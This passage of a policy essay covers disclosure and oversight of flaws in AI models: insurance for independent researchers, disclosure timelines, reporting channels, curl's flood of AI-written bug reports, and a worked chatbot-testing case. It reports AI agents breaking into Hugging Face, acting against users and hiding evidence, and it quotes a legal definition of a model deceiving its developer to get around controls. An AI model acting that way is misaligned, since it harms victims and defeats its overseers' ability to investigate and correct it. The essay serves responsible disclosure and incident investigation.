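None of these rules helps a victim much if the researcher has little money. Suppose a court awards $2 million against a programmer with $20,000 in savings. The victim goes without 99% of the award, and the programmer is ruined. The threat of an even larger award would hardly make him more careful, since he can't lose more than he has.

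Insurance would help with this, and it can also make people work more carefully. BUGSS, for example, tracks its members' materials partly to keep its insurance. A training programme, a non-profit or the host of a review panel could buy a group policy for independent AI researchers. The policy would have to name the researchers themselves, because one that covered only the host would leave them to pay any damages they owed. The insurer could require the safety test and the outside check as a condition of cover.

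The premium might be affordable. In an invented example, if each of 1,000 members had a 1 in 1,000 chance of facing a successful claim in a given year, and the average claim cost $200,000, the expected cost would be $200 per member. Administration and a margin for error might raise the premium to $300. An insurer without any claims history would probably charge more, set a low limit and exclude deliberate harm. A legislature therefore shouldn't require insurance for private experiments or ordinary probing. It could require insurance for publishing an altered version of a recent, highly capable model, provided that individuals can buy it.

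Victims would still bear any losses above the policy's limit. The EU directive permits member states to compensate victims through special schemes when the liable party is insolvent, preferably without public money. A legislature could set up a similar fund for injuries from modified models, paid for by the companies that earn the most from AI. Developers would resent that some of their money covered other people's mistakes, but otherwise the losses would stay with injured people who never chose to use the model.

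## Handling flaw reports and publication

Software security has an established process for handling flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, they agree on a publication date, the company issues a patch, and the researcher publishes. The wait is often about 90 days, and it works because both sides know they are waiting for a patch. With an AI model, the developer may have no patch to offer, other companies' models may have the same flaw, and the two sides may disagree about whether the behavior is a flaw.

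### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Many software bugs appear every time someone follows the same steps, but a chatbot may answer a question dangerously once and safely the next 19 times. A single screenshot therefore proves little, and a developer that tries the question twice may conclude in good faith that nothing is wrong.

Repairs are just as uncertain. A developer can add a filter or train the model further, but this usually makes the bad answer rarer without ruling it out, and may make the model refuse reasonable questions. If the model is open-weight, a repair doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

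Flaws often carry over between models, so a researcher who tells only one developer before publishing may expose users of other developers' models. Telling every affected developer takes longer, and each extra recipient could leak the finding.

Transluce, a non-profit lab that tests AI systems, deals with these differences by sorting its findings into two groups. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a security vulnerability must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. Transluce tells developers about these vulnerabilities before it tells the public. They include a few very serious weaknesses in safeguards, such as a "universal" jailbreak that works on almost any forbidden request. Transluce calls most of the other problems it finds behavioural flaws.

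This is a sensible division, because secrecy is only useful if somebody can use the time to reduce the harm. The length of the wait should depend on who gets hurt in the meantime:

- **The flaw hurts people who ask honest questions.** They need a warning within days, even if the full report comes later.
- **The flaw helps attackers, and the developer can fix it.** The researcher should wait for the fix, up to a fixed limit. The 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice is a reasonable default.
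- **The flaw helps attackers, and nobody can fix it.** Waiting achieves little. The researcher should publish the fact that it exists and keep back the details that make it work.
- **The flaw is in an open-weight model.** Two weeks' notice lets hosting sites and companies that run the model add their own filters.

### What to write down

A researcher should keep the record while testing, because developers change their products without notice and a result from Tuesday may be impossible to repeat on Friday. A standard report form would let a recipient compare findings and spot duplicates. It needs at least:

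1. the product, the model version if known, and the date and time of each test
2. the exact inputs, the settings and any earlier messages in the conversation
3. the number of attempts and the number of failures for each input
4. the rule for deciding what counted as a failure, and who applied it
5. who could be harmed, and how
6. other models tested, with their results
7. the proposed publication date.

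The third item is the main difference between a good report and an anecdote. It also helps in judging severity, which depends on how bad one failure is, how often it happens and how many people will encounter it. If 10,000 people a week asked similar questions, even a 3% failure rate would give about 300 of them a dangerous answer. Researchers should state in the report that the rate among ordinary users is probably lower, because researchers tend to choose wordings that trigger the failure.

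Results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. A flaw report needs the same treatment, or people will keep quoting it after newer models have replaced the one tested.

### Where a report can go now

Anthropic's disclosure terms, as CyberScoop quotes them, bar researchers from revealing a vulnerability to the public or a third party without notice from the company. They also support the researcher's right to publish and "ask only to coordinate on the timing". That request is fair, but researchers need to know when the coordination ends. The third-party rule is also a problem, because it covers other developers whose systems have the same flaw. A policy should explicitly allow researchers to warn them.

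OpenAI has a form for encrypted reports of security incidents and requires people to share the information "unconditionally". This probably means that a reporter can't make the report depend on a reply or a publication date, but can still say when they plan to publish.

Bounties pay researchers for reporting flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the highest sum is for exceptional critical findings. OpenAI's separate bounty for safety flaws excludes most jailbreaks, so someone who measures bad medical advice from a model may find no programme that accepts the result.

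California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from anyone, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal. On the form, people enter the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

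The definition of such an incident is very narrow. It covers:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm on the law's catastrophic scale, such as more than 50 deaths
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

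A single patient's death after following a chatbot's overdose advice would probably not meet the definition. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and both are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary without names. A legislature could cheaply improve this system by requiring the office to acknowledge each public report and to pass reports outside the definition to an agency that can use them.

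| Channel | What it accepts | Main drawback for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Security vulnerabilities | Restricts warning other developers |
| OpenAI's incident form | Security incidents | The reporter can't set conditions |
| OpenAI's bounties | Security flaws and listed safety flaws | Most jailbreaks and bad advice fall outside |
| California's portal | Critical safety incidents | The state need not read the report |

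None of these handles an ordinary behavioural flaw that several developers share. Developers should widen their own programmes to cover such flaws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* notes that draft NIST guidance already recommends that developers have a disclosure policy and protect outside safety researchers. Evaluation organisations have begun to set their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce follows, requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy, but it doesn't oblige developers to respond to anyone.

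When a flaw affects several developers' models, a neutral coordinator could take one report, test it on the main models and notify every developer whose model fails, with the same deadline for each. The researcher would no longer have to find a contact and negotiate a date with each developer. The coordinator would hold a collection of working attacks, though, so it would need good security and should delete what it no longer needs.

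### Investigating after an incident

Sometimes the report concerns something an AI agent has already done, and the victim doesn't know which developer to tell. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

On 28 July 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, the organisation published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. They would ask two sets of questions:

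- **What happened?** Which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances.
- **Why?** Whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, the developer would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

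The brief investigation at OpenAI that followed fell well short of this. Individuals could help with later investigations if investigators published transcripts, because many readers may notice things that a small team on a deadline missed. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide the evidence. Developers should therefore keep their logs where the agents can't alter them.

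### When reports overwhelm the people who read them

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free data-transfer program maintained by a small team. During 2025 the team received more and more worthless vulnerability reports written with AI. LWN describes several remedies tried by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg shut down curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

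In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reports that worthless submissions stopped being a problem after curl returned to HackerOne in March. About 15–16% of reports described a real vulnerability, slightly more than before the AI flood, although nearly all reporters now used AI. Ending payments may have driven away people who were submitting reports on the chance of being paid. But AI tools also improved over the same months, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same improvement in reports, so ending payments was probably not the only cause.

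Good reports turned out to be exhausting too. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At that pace, with 15% of them identifying real vulnerabilities, the team has to read about 30 long reports a month to find four or five vulnerabilities.

So curl stopped accepting reports from 1 July to 3 August (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), one report arrived by private e-mail anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. The team had time for other work, and no emergency followed. It was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. Volunteers are entitled to a break like this, but a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people can pay someone to handle reports while others are away.

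Larger organisations have restricted their programmes as well. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July. Garland (2026) describes a freeze at Google in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*. Private schemes save time, but newcomers can't earn an invitation unless somebody reads their first report.

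AI developers can automate much of the checking, which gives them an advantage over curl. If a report includes exact inputs and a claimed failure rate, a script can run each input 100 times and compare the result. A person then reads only the reports whose results match, plus a random sample of the rest in case the script is wrong. The developer could also limit new reporters to two open reports until it confirms one of them. This would stop somebody from sending 50 machine-written reports in an evening, with little effect on careful beginners. Requiring a fee or an employer would exclude many people whose reports are worth reading. Asking whether reporters used AI is pointless, as curl found, and they do nothing wrong by using a chatbot to tidy up their English.

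### Findings too dangerous to publish in full

Some details should stay private, such as a working universal jailbreak or a model's correct instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. The test is how much publishing a detail would add to the existing risk. The researcher can normally still publish the type of flaw, the failure rate, the affected models and the developer's response.

The developer shouldn't have the final word on what is published, because it may mistake embarrassing findings for dangerous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and says that Anthropic redacted nothing. That disclosure is useful, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have known it existed. Charnock and colleagues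 recommend giving developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a removal affects the conclusions.

For most flaws, the researcher's own judgement about what to publish is enough. But one person can misjudge a danger and can't take a publication back, so if the finding concerns weapons of mass destruction or a severe attack that nobody can yet stop, the review panel proposed for project screening should decide which details to withhold, after hearing from the developer. The panel should give its reasons and review the decision every six months.

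Withholding parts of a result makes it harder to check. Two outside experts could check the published summary against the full version. The researcher could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to prove later that the evidence existed when the summary was published. Under California's SB 53, developers that redact their required safety documents must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years, a rule worth copying here.

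### One report from Case A

Suppose the nurse tests 30 wordings of questions about painkillers, 20 times each. A hospital pharmacist rates the 600 answers without seeing which wording produced them, and judges 18 dangerous, or 3%. Three wordings, in which a worried relative asks for help, produced 15 dangerous answers out of 60 (25%). The other 27 produced 3 out of 540 (about 0.6%). Reporting only the overall 3% would have hidden this difference. She tries the three wordings on a rival company's chatbot, and it gives dangerous answers too.

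| Date in 2027 | What she does |
|---|---|
| 8 January | Sends both developers a one-page plan with a stopping point |
| 11–22 January | Runs the tests, starting a new conversation each time |
| 25 January | Reports to both developers and proposes to publish on 8 March, 30 working days later |
| 1 February | Writes again to the rival, which hasn't replied; the first developer has confirmed the flaw |
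| 8 February | Publishes a short warning that chatbots can give unsafe painkiller advice, without the wordings |
| 22 February | Hears from the first developer that it has changed the model |
| 23–26 February | Repeats the 600 questions and adds ten new "worried relative" wordings, 20 times each |
| 8 March | Publishes her method, the failure rates and both companies' responses, but not the wordings that worked |
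| 7 June | Tests again, and releases the wordings if they have stopped working |

The new wordings matter because a developer can train a model to answer the exact questions in a report safely without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose the original 600 questions now produce three dangerous answers, or 0.5%, but the 200 new ones produce 14, or 7%. The developer has reduced the flaw but not removed it, and the researcher's report on 8 March should give both figures.

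If the first developer asks her to wait until the end of April, she can offer to keep the wordings private for longer and still publish the rest on time, because patients are asking these questions now and the warning gives an attacker almost no help. The rival's silence doesn't change the date either. She should send the rival the final text a few days before publication so that it can correct any mistakes.
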